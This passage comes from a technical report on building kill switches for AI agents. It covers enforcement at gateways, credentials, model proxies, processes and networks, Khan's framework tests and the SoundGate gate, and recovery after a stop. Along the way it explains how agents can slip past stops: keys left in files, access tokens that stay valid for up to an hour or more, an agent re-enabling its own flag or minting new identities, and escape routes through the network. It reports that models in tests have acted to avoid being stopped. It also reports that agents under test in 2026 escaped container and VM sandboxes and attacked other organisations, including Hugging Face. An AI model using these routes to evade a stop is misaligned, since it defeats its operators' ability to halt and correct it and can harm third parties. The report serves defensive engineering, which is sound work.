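A gateway can refuse a tool call even if the harness is stuck or has missed the stop command. MintMCP's *Operational controls*, the manual of a commercial gateway, describes a single setting that rejects every tool call in an organisation. It applies to calls by people as well as agents, and open sessions fail on their next request. MintMCP claims the change takes effect immediately, but publishes no measurements. The administration pages and the activity log stay available, so staff can investigate and restore service.

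The agent keeps running after the gateway closes. Each call through the gateway returns an error, which the harness sends to the model, and the model may respond by trying other tools. This loop continues to cost money until something ends it. Commands on the agent's own machine also continue if they don't pass through the gateway.

An agent that connects directly to the outside service bypasses the gateway, and it may find a key that lets it do so, as the PocketOS agent did. A gateway protects best when it alone holds the real keys and the agent has only a credential for the gateway, because an agent that bypasses the gateway then has no key for the outside service. Network rules that force all traffic through the gateway would block direct connections made with keys left in files.

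Changing a key that the gateway holds does not reliably stop the agent. MintMCP picks up a new key from a connected key store within about five minutes, and calls through the gateway then succeed again. Replacing the key keeps out anyone who has stolen a copy, but the agent can still use the gateway unless the operator also blocks its access.

### Why a revoked credential may still work

Revoking an agent's credentials blocks it at the services it calls. How quickly this happens depends on how those services check credentials. If the payment provider looks up the refund agent's key in its own database on every call, deleting the key blocks the next call. Many corporate systems instead use access tokens, which are issued by an identity provider such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID and expire after a limited time.

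An access token often contains a digitally signed statement of who issued it, which service it is for, which identity it belongs to and when it expires. The service can check the signature and contents without contacting the issuer. Microsoft tells services to validate an agent's token by checking its intended recipient, expiry time and issuer, along with the agent's details and permissions. If the operator disables the agent a minute after Entra ID issues a token, the token doesn't change, so a service that checks only the token will accept it until it expires.

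This design makes calls fast and lets services keep working if the identity provider goes down. But it also means that disabling an identity stops the agent from getting its next token without necessarily cancelling the one it has. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* says that ordinary applications get no new tokens after deactivation but can use existing ones until they expire. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026) says they usually expire within an hour. A later article from the same site, *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026), gives lifetimes of 60 or 90 minutes.

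Okta's product for AI agents has the same limitation. Its "kill switch" is a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. As of June 2026, the product had no automatic trigger for this procedure.

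An order can arrive at any moment in a token's life, so on average half the lifetime remains, and at worst nearly all of it:

```
average further access = token lifetime / 2
longest further access = token lifetime
```

An agent that makes two writes a second could make an average of 3,600 more after a stop order if it has a 60-minute token, and 7,200 at worst. With a 90-minute token, the worst case is 10,800. The five-second flag in the earlier example allowed ten writes.

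Microsoft's agent identities probably behave similarly. They are built on service principals, the records that Entra ID already used for applications, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to prevent an agent from receiving tokens, but not how long tokens already issued keep working. Elsewhere, Microsoft says that Entra ID re-evaluates its access policies whenever an agent requests a token, typically when the old one expires or a critical event occurs. An operator should therefore allow for an hour or more of continued access, unless a test with the particular agent and service shows that access ends sooner.

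Agents often hold several tokens. Microsoft notes that an agent that calls two services typically needs a separate token for each. The tokens may expire at different times, so the agent keeps some access until the last one stops working.

### Shortening the life of a token

The most direct remedy is a shorter token lifetime. With a five-minute token, the example agent can make at most 600 further writes, and 300 on average. The token works much like a lease, except that the receiving service enforces the expiry, so a faulty harness can't override it. But each agent has to obtain at least twelve tokens an hour instead of one, and if the identity provider fails for longer than five minutes, all the agents that depend on it lose access.

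Alternatively, the service can check each token with the issuer when it arrives, which is known as introspection. Revocation then takes effect on the next call. The check adds a network round trip to every request, and the service's operators have to decide whether it should fail open or closed when the issuer doesn't respond. Caching each result for, for example, 30 seconds reduces the traffic, but a revoked token may then keep working for up to 30 seconds.

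If the identity provider pushes revocation events to services, they do not have to check on every call whether a token is still valid. When an administrator disables an account, for example, the provider notifies the services that accept its tokens, and they reject that account's tokens from then on. Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, is based on an open standard for exchanging security events. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the feature's general release to January 2022. Office 365 for IT Pros says it revokes access in near real time, instead of after 60 or 90 minutes. An administrator can trigger revocation for an application's identity by marking that identity as compromised.

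The feature works only if the service supports these events and the application requests the right kind of token, so Collab365 warns that it is "not a universal switch". The refund agent might lose access to the retailer's Microsoft mailboxes within minutes but still be able to use a token from another issuer at the payment provider.

Pushed events can also lengthen the worst case. An issuer that expects to revoke tokens early can let them last longer, in some cases up to about 28 hours according to Windows Active Directory's *How Entra handles token lifetimes*. If a revocation event failed to reach a service, an agent with such a token could make some 200,000 writes before the token expired. A five-minute token expires without any message, but operators who use pushed events need to know that the events arrive.

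### The model service

An operator can stop an agent from making new tool calls by cutting its connection to the model. This can be done by revoking the agent's key for the model service or by blocking the agent at the proxy that passes the company's requests to models. MuleSoft's kill switch works at this proxy. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes one policy that flags suspicious activity and another that blocks a flagged agent after a person reviews it. Both policies read the agent's identity from its token.

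Blocking an agent's access to the model takes effect at the next model request. A single reply can contain several tool calls, and the harness may still carry out any it has already received. Scheduled tasks and programs that the agent has started also continue, because they no longer need the model.

An agent can get around the block if it has another route to a model. MuleSoft's customers have to apply the kill-switch policy to each proxy where they want it to work, and only gateways that they run themselves support it. MuleSoft's launch announcement makes the broader claim that quarantine blocks traffic at every model proxy at once and stops other agents from accepting the quarantined agent's requests. The documentation describes blocking only at proxies with the policy applied, and is safer to plan around. An agent with its own key to a model company, or with a model on its own machine,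 would not need a proxy.

### Processes and virtual machines

Operators can suspend an agent by pausing its harness process, so that the operating system keeps the process's memory but gives it no more processor time. They can terminate the agent by killing that process. Both methods work even if the harness has hung, because neither needs it to respond. A tool running in a separate process may continue. Pausing the whole virtual machine stops every process on it, including any monitoring software. It does not stop a sub-agent on another machine or a request that an outside service has already accepted.

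Software that restarts failed programs can undo the termination, so the operator has to disable the restart first or stop the agent at a level where the runtime won't override the stop. CrowdStrike, a US security company, says its product lets an administrator terminate a running agent, prevent it from starting again on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. The product launched on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*.

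At launch, CrowdStrike's software could not yet stop an agent on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs. CrowdStrike's announcement says the software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", and DQ Channels also reports that endpoint termination was still planned. In September, SiliconANGLE reported that the gateway was in pre-beta, with general availability due the next quarter. Based on these reports, an early customer could block an agent's traffic through the gateway, but the agent's process could keep running and changing local files.

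Controls on the agent's own machine may fail if the agent gains control of that machine. NVIDIA, which makes the OpenShell runtime, offers protection against this in its Open Agent Safety Platform of September 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a sandbox isolated by the kernel, the core of the operating system. If an agent tries to leave the sandbox, the platform can use separate hardware to quarantine it. An agent that broke out would still have no direct way to switch off that hardware. The description comes from NVIDIA's press release, so it explains the design but doesn't show how well it works.

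### The network

Cutting the network blocks calls that bypass the harness and the gateway, including those made with a forgotten key. The operator can do this by changing firewall rules or disconnecting a virtual machine from its network. Some firewall rules affect only new connections, so a complete stop also requires closing existing ones, which the agent may otherwise be able to keep using.

Disconnecting a machine from the network leaves its processes running, and they can still alter local files. Worker processes on other machines continue with tasks they have already received. If the agent has left a program that starts a task when a regular signal stops, disconnection may trigger it. The operator can also lose the agent's logs and the ability to send it further orders, unless those use a separate connection. The agent may be able to bypass the block through any permitted route out,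 such as a shared internal service that forwards requests.

### Keeping the switch beyond the agent's permissions

None of these controls is dependable if the agent can reverse it. Models in tests have sometimes acted to avoid being stopped. An agent could also undo a stop during ordinary work. If the retailer asks a maintenance agent to find out why refunds aren't going out, the agent may discover that `refund_agent_enabled` is false and set it to true.

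The agent's account should therefore have no permission to change the flag, the harness, the gateway's rules or the system that starts and stops processes. It should also be unable to give itself new credentials. Microsoft lists the permissions that allow an account to create agent identities. An agent with one of these permissions might replace its own identity after an administrator disabled it. Microsoft also offers a policy that blocks every agent identity in a company's account, including new ones, so it would also block the replacement.

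An agent can sometimes get around a kill switch through administrative access. MintMCP's kill switch leaves its administration server running, because requests to that server take a different path from ordinary tool calls. Staff need the server to diagnose the problem, but it can also restart connectors and change their settings. If an administrator had connected an agent to it, that agent would keep those powers while the rest of the gateway was closed. A coding agent that runs under an administrator's login can usually do whatever the administrator can, possibly including undoing the stop.

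### How much to stop

The scope of a stop determines how much legitimate work is stopped along with the faulty work. Blocking one request would prevent Ben's £200 refund but not the next mistake. Stopping one session would end the agent's work on Ben's ticket, but the agent would keep overpaying other customers. The faulty instructions affected every refund, so the retailer needed to stop the agent in all its sessions. If several agents shared a stolen key, the retailer might have to stop the whole tenant, meaning every agent in the company's account.

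MuleSoft advertises stops at the level of a request, a session, an agent and a tenant. Its step-by-step documentation covers only how to quarantine an agent. MuleSoft identifies the agent by an exact match with a value in its token, so if two agents used the same value, quarantining one would block both.

Microsoft lets administrators stop a group of agents, a scope between the single agent and the whole tenant. Administrators can create several agents, such as all the sales assistants in a company, from one blueprint, a shared template, and later disable them together. Disabling the agents keeps their identities for later use. Deleting the blueprint also deletes the identities created from it, and Microsoft allows 30 days to reverse the deletion.

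A tenant-wide stop may not reach every agent. Agents from earlier versions of Microsoft's Copilot Studio may have ordinary application identities, which a policy aimed at agent identities would miss. Microsoft also recommends creating the blocking policies in report-only mode, so that administrators can see their effect before enforcing them. That makes sense as preparation, but a policy left in report-only mode during an emergency will only log what it would have blocked, without stopping any agents.

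Stopping an agent together with all its sub-agents is harder, because the operator has to know which agent started which. A blueprint doesn't record this, since it groups agents by template. MuleSoft's exact match would miss a sub-agent with a different identifier. If the operator stops the sub-agents first, the parent may treat them as failed and start replacements. It is safer to prevent new sub-agents from starting, then stop the parent, and then stop the remaining sub-agents. Engineers can make this easier by giving each task an identifier that every sub-agent inherits, so the gateway can refuse all calls that carry it.

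TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists products from two other makers. Straiker's can suspend an agent or remove its access to particular tools, and Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. A narrow stop still needs the right target, and Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, quoted in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, says the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in that view, but the earlier comparison of fast and slow detection supports it.

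The retailer would do best to block the refund agent's refund tool at the gateway first, which stops refunds from the next call onward and preserves the agent's state. It could then suspend the agent and revoke its credentials, in case the agent has another route to the payment provider. Cutting the network makes more sense when staff suspect an intruder controls the agent or don't know what connections it has.

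| Enforcement point | What a stop blocks | How soon | What can still run | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in context | Nothing, unless the model complies | At the model's next reply, if at all | The whole agent | A model that misses or disregards the message |
| Harness | New tool calls and model requests | At the next check | Tools and sub-agents already started | A hung harness, a path without the check, or an agent that can edit the harness |
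| Gateway | Tool calls that pass through it | At the next call | The loop, model requests and local commands | A direct connection with another key |
| Credentials | Calls that need the revoked credential | Next call with server-side checks; near real time with pushed events; otherwise at expiry, often 60 to 90 minutes | The loop, local commands and work already accepted | A token that is still valid, or a second credential |
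| Model service | New output from the model | At the next model request | Tool calls already received, scheduled tasks and launched programs | A backup model, a local model or an unprotected proxy |
| Process or virtual machine | Everything that runs inside it | When the operating system or host carries out the order | Remote sub-agents and work already accepted | Automatic restart, or a copy on another machine |
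| Network | Traffic on the blocked routes | When the rule takes effect, if it also closes open connections | Local processes and remote work | Another permitted route |

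## What happens to work already under way

A harness that checks its flag before every tool call can still issue a refund after the supervisor has pressed stop. Suppose the harness checks the flag and is allowed to proceed. Ten milliseconds later the supervisor sets the flag to false, and ten milliseconds after that the harness sends the refund request. Checking closer to the call shortens this gap but can't close it, because the flag and the money are in different systems. The stop can prevent the refund only until the refund reaches its commit point, after which the payment tool can't withdraw it.

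### Before and after the commit point

The preprint *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests how agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses, respond to stop orders. It counts an action as done only at its commit point, for example when a mail system accepts an e-mail for delivery or a request captures a payment. Writing the tool call and submitting it for approval both come before that point.

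| Where the refund has got to | Past the commit point? | What a stop achieves now |
|---|---|---|
| The model has written the refund call, but the harness has not run it | No | Prevents the refund |
| A gateway is holding the call for approval | No | Prevents the refund, if the gateway drops the held call |
| The request is on its way to the payment provider | The retailer cannot tell | Possibly nothing |
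| The provider has accepted the refund and queued it (Carla) | Yes | Nothing, though the provider may cancel the refund on request |
| The money has arrived (Ben) | Yes | Nothing |

Carla's refund is past its commit point because only the provider can now cancel it, even though no money has moved. A request in transit is the most awkward case, because if the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the retailer doesn't know whether the provider received the request and has to ask the provider.

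Some actions have more than one commit point. A card payment often starts with an authorisation, which reserves the customer's money, and ends with a capture, which takes it. An agent that stops between the two leaves the money reserved until somebody releases it or the authorisation expires.

### Four conditions for a true stop

Khan sets four conditions that a framework's stop controls should meet:

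- **Approval:** while a run waits for a person's decision, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
- **Rejection:** an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** each intended action takes effect at most once, however often the run pauses and resumes.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller sees that the run has stopped, none of its further actions takes effect.

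An operator with a kill switch depends most directly on the last condition. The other three matter when the agent pauses instead of ending, or when someone restarts it.

Khan tested six frameworks with small programs that contained no language model. Each program used one kind of stop and recorded when its side effect happened. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. None of the frameworks met all the conditions that applied to it.

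| Framework | Action running beside an approval request | Action completed before the request, after resumption | Tool still running at cancellation | Tool still running at timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Lands during the pause | Happens again | Lands afterwards | Lands afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Lands during the pause | Happens again | Lands afterwards | Lands afterwards |
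| LlamaIndex Workflows | Lands during the pause | Not repeated | Lands afterwards | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Lands during the pause | Not repeated | Lands afterwards | Lands afterwards |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Lands during the pause | Not repeated | Lands afterwards | No late effect |
| CrewAI | No approval before an action | Not tested | Lands afterwards | Lands while the caller waits past the deadline |

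The failure during an approval pause is the most serious. Suppose the refund agent asks a supervisor to approve Ben's £200 refund and, in the same step, sends the e-mail that promises him the money. The framework pauses only the branch that contains the request, so Ben gets the e-mail even if the supervisor rejects the refund. A faster decision wouldn't prevent this, because the framework finishes the step before it accepts a decision.

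Both versions of LangGraph repeat actions because they restart the paused part of the workflow from its beginning. Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote it. In Python, a tool that blocked a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) kept running after cancellation in every framework. Khan also tried the same tool as asynchronous code, which regularly returns control to the framework, and it stopped cleanly in all three frameworks tested. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running. OpenAI's SDK avoids one of these failures by not allowing a timeout on a tool that it cannot interrupt.

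Few of these frameworks explicitly promise what Khan tested for, but Khan claims that their documentation and the names of their controls lead operators to expect it. Khan tested versions from mid-2026, and later releases may behave differently.

To check that the approval failure was not limited to hand-written examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph, which runs all the parts of a workflow that are ready together as one step, then moves on to the next. All 577 side effects that shared a step with the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 363 downstream of the request did, nor did any of the 331 on parallel branches that were due in a later step. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the failure by placing every consequential action after the approval it depends on, but only if the developer controls the order of actions, which the model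 often chooses instead.

### How often models trigger the failure

Khan next connected four live models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times across three tasks likely to trigger the failure. A consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none.

Whenever a model requested the consequential action and another call in the same turn, the action took effect during the pause. This was almost inevitable because Khan's test workflow put the approval request and the action on parallel branches. How often models make such combined requests is uncertain and varies greatly with the task.

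On τ-bench, a retail and airline customer service benchmark that Khan did not write, models mostly made changes one at a time. GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval, and none also contained a harmless look-up. Claude never put two changes in one batch, while GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs made up of two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks also contain at least two changes.

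So an operator might run a refund agent for months and see the failure only after adding a second tool or changing the model. Khan found 13 public reports of related faults, mostly actions repeated when an agent resumed and flaws in how frameworks handle several approval requests at once. None describes an action taking effect while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. Users may not notice when this happens, but the reports give no evidence that it is common.

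### What a recorded history prevents

Developers who want a workflow to survive crashes often use a durable-execution engine such as Temporal, which saves each completed step. A Temporal workflow is a program that calls activities, the pieces of code that do outside work such as sending a payment. Temporal saves each activity's result in a history. If the machine fails, another machine runs the workflow's code again from the start, but takes the results of completed activities from the history instead of repeating the activities.

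Khan ran the same tests on Temporal. After an activity had completed its side effect and while the workflow was waiting for approval, Khan shut down the worker and made a new one replay the full history. The side effect still happened only once. But the history did not protect against actions taken during an approval pause, because it shows which actions have finished and does not hold back the rest. An activity on a parallel branch completed while the workflow was waiting, and a later rejection could not reverse it. Khan does not count this as a broken promise, since Temporal does not suggest in its documentation that waiting on one branch pauses the others.

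In Temporal, whether a cancellation stops a running activity depends on the activity's code. Temporal's *Cancel a Workflow* explains that a running activity receives a cancellation the next time it sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working. In Khan's test, an activity without heartbeats still produced its side effect after the caller had seen the cancellation, while one with heartbeats stopped in time. An activity that had passed its deadline also went on to finish its work.

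Temporal users have reported the same problem. In the forum thread *How Do I Terminate All Tasks in an Activity?*, a developer cancels an activity and finds that the script it started is still running on a remote machine. Someone replies that Temporal can only notify the activity, and that the activity's own code has to stop whatever it started. In *Activities still running after workflow is terminated*, another user reports an activity that kept writing to its log after its workflow had ended and its five-minute limit had passed.

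### A gate in front of every side effect

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. It is a gateway specialised in stops. Every tool has to ask it before making a side effect, and acts only if the answer is "release". The request carries a run identifier for the agent's current job and a key for the intended action, such as the refund on a particular order. SoundGate applies its rules in this order:

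```
when a tool asks to act for (run, key):
    if the run is on the cancelled list:          refuse
    if (run, key) is on the released list:        refuse as a duplicate
    if (run, key) is on the rejected list:        refuse
    if the action needs approval:                 hold it for a decision
    otherwise:                                    release it and record the release
```

If a tool keeps running after a cancellation and tries to issue a refund a minute later, SoundGate blocks the refund because the run is on the cancelled list. If the framework repeats a step that already issued a refund, SoundGate blocks the second refund as a duplicate. Cancelling a run also drops its held actions.

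SoundGate holds individual actions for approval while the rest of the agent keeps working. If the retailer marks refunds as needing approval but not e-mails, Ben still gets the e-mail promising him £200 while his refund waits. To stop the e-mail too, the retailer has to mark e-mails as needing approval, and the supervisor has to reject both actions.

With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. In 20 retail episodes from τ-bench, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median added delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Khan built both SoundGate and the tests, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

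A framework could solve the problem internally. Khan argues that when an approval request shares a step with another side effect, the framework can either delay that side effect until the decision, which is slower, or add its own check before the commit point. Otherwise, the side effect can happen during the pause. An external gate has the practical advantage that one installation can serve several frameworks without each having to fix its own scheduler.

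Duplicate prevention depends on how the harness makes its keys. If it makes a new random key for every attempt, a repeated refund looks like a new one. If the key is only the order number, and Anna later reports that the toaster in the same order is broken too, SoundGate refuses a refund she should get. A key made from the order and the item avoids both mistakes. Khan suggests, as one option, computing the key from the call's arguments, but Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a model restored to an earlier state may word its request differently, which would change the key.

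SoundGate still leaves a gap between the check and the action. If it releases a refund a moment before the supervisor cancels the run, the tool still sends the refund, and Khan accepts that no gate can recall an action already under way at an outside service. A control panel should therefore show a stop as complete only when each released action has returned a result or someone has confirmed what happened to it. Operators can use drills to measure how long that takes.

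### What the gate depends on

All of this depends on every side effect going through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it acts without the gate's approval and no error appears. Khan therefore also tested operating-system network restrictions that let a tool's process connect only to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails the first time it tries to contact an outside service, so developers find the mistake. Network restrictions don't cover changes made through shared files or memory on the same machine, so Khan used additional operating-system limits for those.

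If the gate is down, tools must refuse to act. Khan killed the gate during a run and confirmed that the tools refused. The gate can write each decision to disk before replying, and after a restart it still refused duplicate actions and actions from cancelled runs. A held action can wait forever if no one decides on it, so Khan added a small program that rejects held actions after a time limit.

Khan formally verified the gate's rules, using mathematical proof and exhaustive checking by computer. It showed that in whatever order requests, decisions and cancellations occur, the rules never release the same action twice within a run, never release a rejected action, and never release anything for a run after its cancellation. The verification and the accompanying random tests also exposed two errors in earlier versions, one of which could have released an action twice.

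These proofs concern a mathematical model of the rules. To check that the real program matches the model, Khan ran 12 million random operations through both and found no difference, which is a strong test but doesn't prove that they always match. The verification does not cover the programming language's standard library, the network, the disk or the code that connects each tool to the gate. It also can't show that every tool uses the gate or that the person who approves an action has judged it correctly.

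### Immediate and controlled stops

SoundGate determines which actions may begin, but operators must also decide what happens to a half-finished job. Engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping industrial machines. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it makes a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it makes a controlled stop and keeps its power. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, only categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger.

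Killing an agent's processes resembles a category 0 stop. Letting the agent complete or reverse its current operation before ending its processes and revoking its credentials resembles category 1. Suspending an agent but leaving its credentials valid is closest to category 2, because anything that wakes the agent restores its ability to act. On this analogy, suspension alone is a weak response to an emergency.

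Cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop a machine, because a heavy axis keeps moving for a while. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* warns people to stay out of the area until it has come to rest. Similarly, actions an agent has already started can still take effect after it is stopped. If staff start correcting customers' accounts before the agent's pending refunds have gone through, they will correct the wrong balances.

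Suppose the retailer's agent is moving customers' store credit from an old database to a new one. For each customer, it writes the balance to the new database and then deletes it from the old one. An immediate stop between the two operations leaves a customer with the same credit in both places, and she might spend it twice. In a controlled stop, the agent finishes moving that customer's credit, records its progress and doesn't start on another customer. If both balances were in one database, the agent could change them in a single transaction, a group of operations that the database applies completely or not at all. An immediate stop would then be safe, because the database discards an unfinished transaction when the connection breaks.

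A controlled stop is less attractive if the migration itself is doing the damage. If the agent is writing wrong balances and deleting the correct ones, finishing the current customer's migration destroys one more correct balance. An immediate stop leaves a duplicate, which staff can repair more easily than a missing balance. An immediate stop is also safer when an intruder may control the agent, because allowing time for clean-up gives the intruder time to act.

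Whether to stop a payment immediately or in a controlled way depends on whether the request has been sent. Before then, an immediate stop prevents the payment and leaves little to clean up. Afterwards, killing the payment tool no longer prevents the payment and loses the reply that would have confirmed it. In that case, the retailer would do better to block all new actions at the gateway at once, give the tool perhaps ten seconds to receive and record the reply, and then end the process. If the agent has authorised a card payment but not captured it, a controlled stop can also release the hold on the customer's money.

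Temporal's *Cancellation* gives similar advice for workflows. It recommends cancelling in most cases, because a cancelled workflow can run a clean-up activity. It recommends terminating a workflow only when it is stuck, because termination gives its code no chance to respond. For agents, ordinary code should do the clean-up, because a model that chooses the clean-up steps may issue more refunds. The controlled stop also needs a time limit, after which the operator's software ends the processes even if the clean-up is unfinished. Otherwise, a hung tool could delay the stop indefinitely.

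The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* notes that the Act does not define that state. The retailer's engineers would have to define it for each type of job before an incident. The migration could stop between customers, for example, and a refund could stop after the provider has replied.

### Sub-agents and queued jobs

SoundGate cancels work by run identifier, so after a stop it will keep releasing a sub-agent's refunds unless the sub-agent has inherited its parent's identifier. Jobs in the retailer's own queues need the same identifier. A worker program should check it when taking a job from the queue, to avoid pointless work. The gate should check it again before the side effect, because the worker may have taken the job before the stop. Freezing the queue is usually better than emptying it, because investigators can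 then see what the agent had planned, and some of the jobs may be legitimate.

Killing a worker can also cause a job to run twice. Many queues hand a job to another worker if the first one disappears without confirming that it has finished. If the first worker had already sent Carla's refund, the second may send it again. Using the same key for both attempts prevents this, as long as the gate or the payment provider checks for duplicates.

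Scheduled tasks are easier to miss because nothing visible happens until they start. An opinion article in Gulf News warns that when a dashboard shows no activity, businesses can think the problem has ended while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It advises them to check for unfinished transactions and active scheduled tasks before restarting an agent.

### Keeping a record of what happened

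Investigators need to know what the agent had done, what it was about to do and why. *The Law of Stop* finds that none of 40 AI governance instruments fully specifies what an operator must preserve after a stop, so organisations have to decide for themselves.

*AgentRewind* (2026), a system for returning agents to an earlier point in their work, records each model call and tool call in its own entry. A model entry holds the messages, settings and tool descriptions that the harness sent, along with the reply. A tool entry holds the tool's name, arguments, result and any error. With such a record, the retailer could see that the text sent to the model before Ben's refund contained the faulty instructions, and that the model had followed them.

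The retailer should also copy the agent's files, the queue and the gate's log before it terminates anything, if the delay is safe, because ending a container may delete its files. SoundGate does not save held actions to disk, since losing one does not harm customers. An investigator may still want to know what the agent was asking to do, so the operator should export the list of held actions before restarting the gate.

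*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, recommends linking every side effect to the records that justified it. With such links, the retailer could list every refund the agent had issued under the faulty instructions and leave the others alone.

### Compensating for completed effects

Once an effect such as Ben's refund has passed its commit point, the operator can often only compensate for it, by taking a new action that offsets the old one. Decisions made before the stop partly determine how much compensation is needed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups an agent's tool calls so that they either all become final or all fail. The system delays effects that can wait, and releases irreversible ones only when the whole group is ready. If the group fails, it discards any unreleased effects and tries to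 compensate for reversible ones that have already happened. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar approach, with full rollback only for local files and data. If the retailer held Ben's e-mail until the provider had confirmed his refund, and sent refunds in a batch every 15 minutes, a stop would often arrive before either had gone out, though customers would wait a little longer for their money.

The model should not choose the compensation for a tool call. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using prompts to find the operation that reverses each call, because the model may generate the wrong one. Engineers can instead specify the compensation when they add the tool. For a refund tool, the compensation might be to cancel the refund if the provider still has it in the queue, and otherwise to send the case to a member of staff.

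A compensation is itself a side effect, with its own commit point and risk of repetition. If a program debits Ben £160, loses the reply and tries again without a stable key, it may take £320. The program also needs credentials that the kill switch has not revoked. The retailer should give it a separate identity with narrow permissions, so that staff can correct payments while the refund agent stays blocked. Few designs deal with this stage. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

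### Resuming without repetition

Developers cannot assume that a framework's "resume" function skips completed work. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a companion study, tested how five frameworks continue after an interruption. CrewAI repeated completed steps that had side effects, although its documentation says a restored run does not repeat completed work. LlamaIndex Workflows comes with a warning that it may repeat work and that developers should make repetition safe. LangGraph can save the results of completed tasks. It reused them after an approval pause but ran completed tasks again after Khan killed the process. Resuming after an immediate stop can therefore be riskier than resuming after a pause.

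Two people who press "resume" at the same time can also cause duplicate actions. When several processes resumed the same paused approval at once, each usually carried out the approved action, so one approval could produce several refunds. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting. Only the first claim succeeded, and the other processes stopped without acting.

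AgentRewind restores the agent's files to a chosen point. To avoid repeating earlier steps, it takes the model replies and tool results up to that point from the log instead of calling the model or running the tools again. Everything after that point runs live. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, also compares the restored tool outputs and database values with the recorded ones before the model acts again.

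A restored record can be out of date because of changes made outside the system while the agent was stopped. If staff recovered £160 from Ben during the stop, the agent's log will still show a £200 refund, and the agent might try to correct it a second time. The operator has to add such changes to the agent's context before it resumes.

SoundGate's duplicate check covers only one run at a time, because it keeps a separate list of released actions for each run. Khan describes no way to reopen a cancelled run. If an agent continues the work under a new run identifier, it could repeat an old refund, and SoundGate would release it as new. The retailer therefore needs a second check that spans runs, such as a permanent key that the payment provider uses to recognise a refund it has already made.

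For each action that the agent had started before the stop, the resuming software could follow these rules:

```
if the log holds a result:
    reuse the result and do not call the tool
else, ask the outside service about the action's key:
    if the service has completed it:        record the result and do not repeat it
    if the service has it in a queue:       wait, or cancel it, before going on
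    if the service has no trace of it:      submit it again with the same key
    if the service cannot answer:           leave the action to a person
```

The service may have no record of Carla's refund because the first request is still in transit. If the software resubmits the refund with the same key and both requests arrive, a provider that checks keys will pay only once. Before resubmitting anything, the software should also confirm that the action is still right. A refund that the agent calculated under the faulty instructions needs a new amount, so a person should cancel the old action and let the agent start again. Once every action is accounted for, the agent is technically ready to resume, but somebody still has to give permission.

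## Keeping a test sandbox apart from real systems

The retailer will want to watch the repaired refund agent handle refunds in a staging sandbox before returning it to production. The trial is harmless only if nothing the agent does there can reach a real customer, bank or mailbox. Engineers use several kinds of separation at once, because each blocks some routes and leaves others open. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped through such openings and broke into other organisations' systems.

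### Walls around the code

The lightest way to give an agent a place to run commands is a container, which gives it its own view of files and processes. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, which carries out every program's requests to read a file or open a connection. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can escape its container and take over the machine, including the other containers.

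A user-space kernel reduces this danger. It is an ordinary program that sits between the agent's code and the real kernel, handles most requests itself and passes on only a few. An attacker then usually needs one flaw in the user-space kernel and another in the real one. But file and network operations are slower, and some programs won't run because the user-space kernel doesn't imitate every feature of the real one.

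A micro-VM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the processor helps to isolate it from the host. If the agent exploits a flaw in that kernel, it gains control of only the micro-VM. Virtualisation software has flaws too, but it offers less to attack than a full kernel does. A micro-VM needs more memory than a container and takes a little longer to start.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face supports isolating agents in virtual machines rather than containers. On 19 July, agents in a test escaped a container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel and took control of the machine beneath. The next day OpenAI made micro-VMs compulsory in that research environment. But a virtual machine alone would not have been enough. On 9 July, two agents had each gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. When one of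 them tried to reach the internet, separate network controls blocked the connection, though the agent later found a way around them.

None of these walls stops a harmful tool call that leaves by a permitted route, so outbound traffic needs rules of its own.

### Outbound traffic

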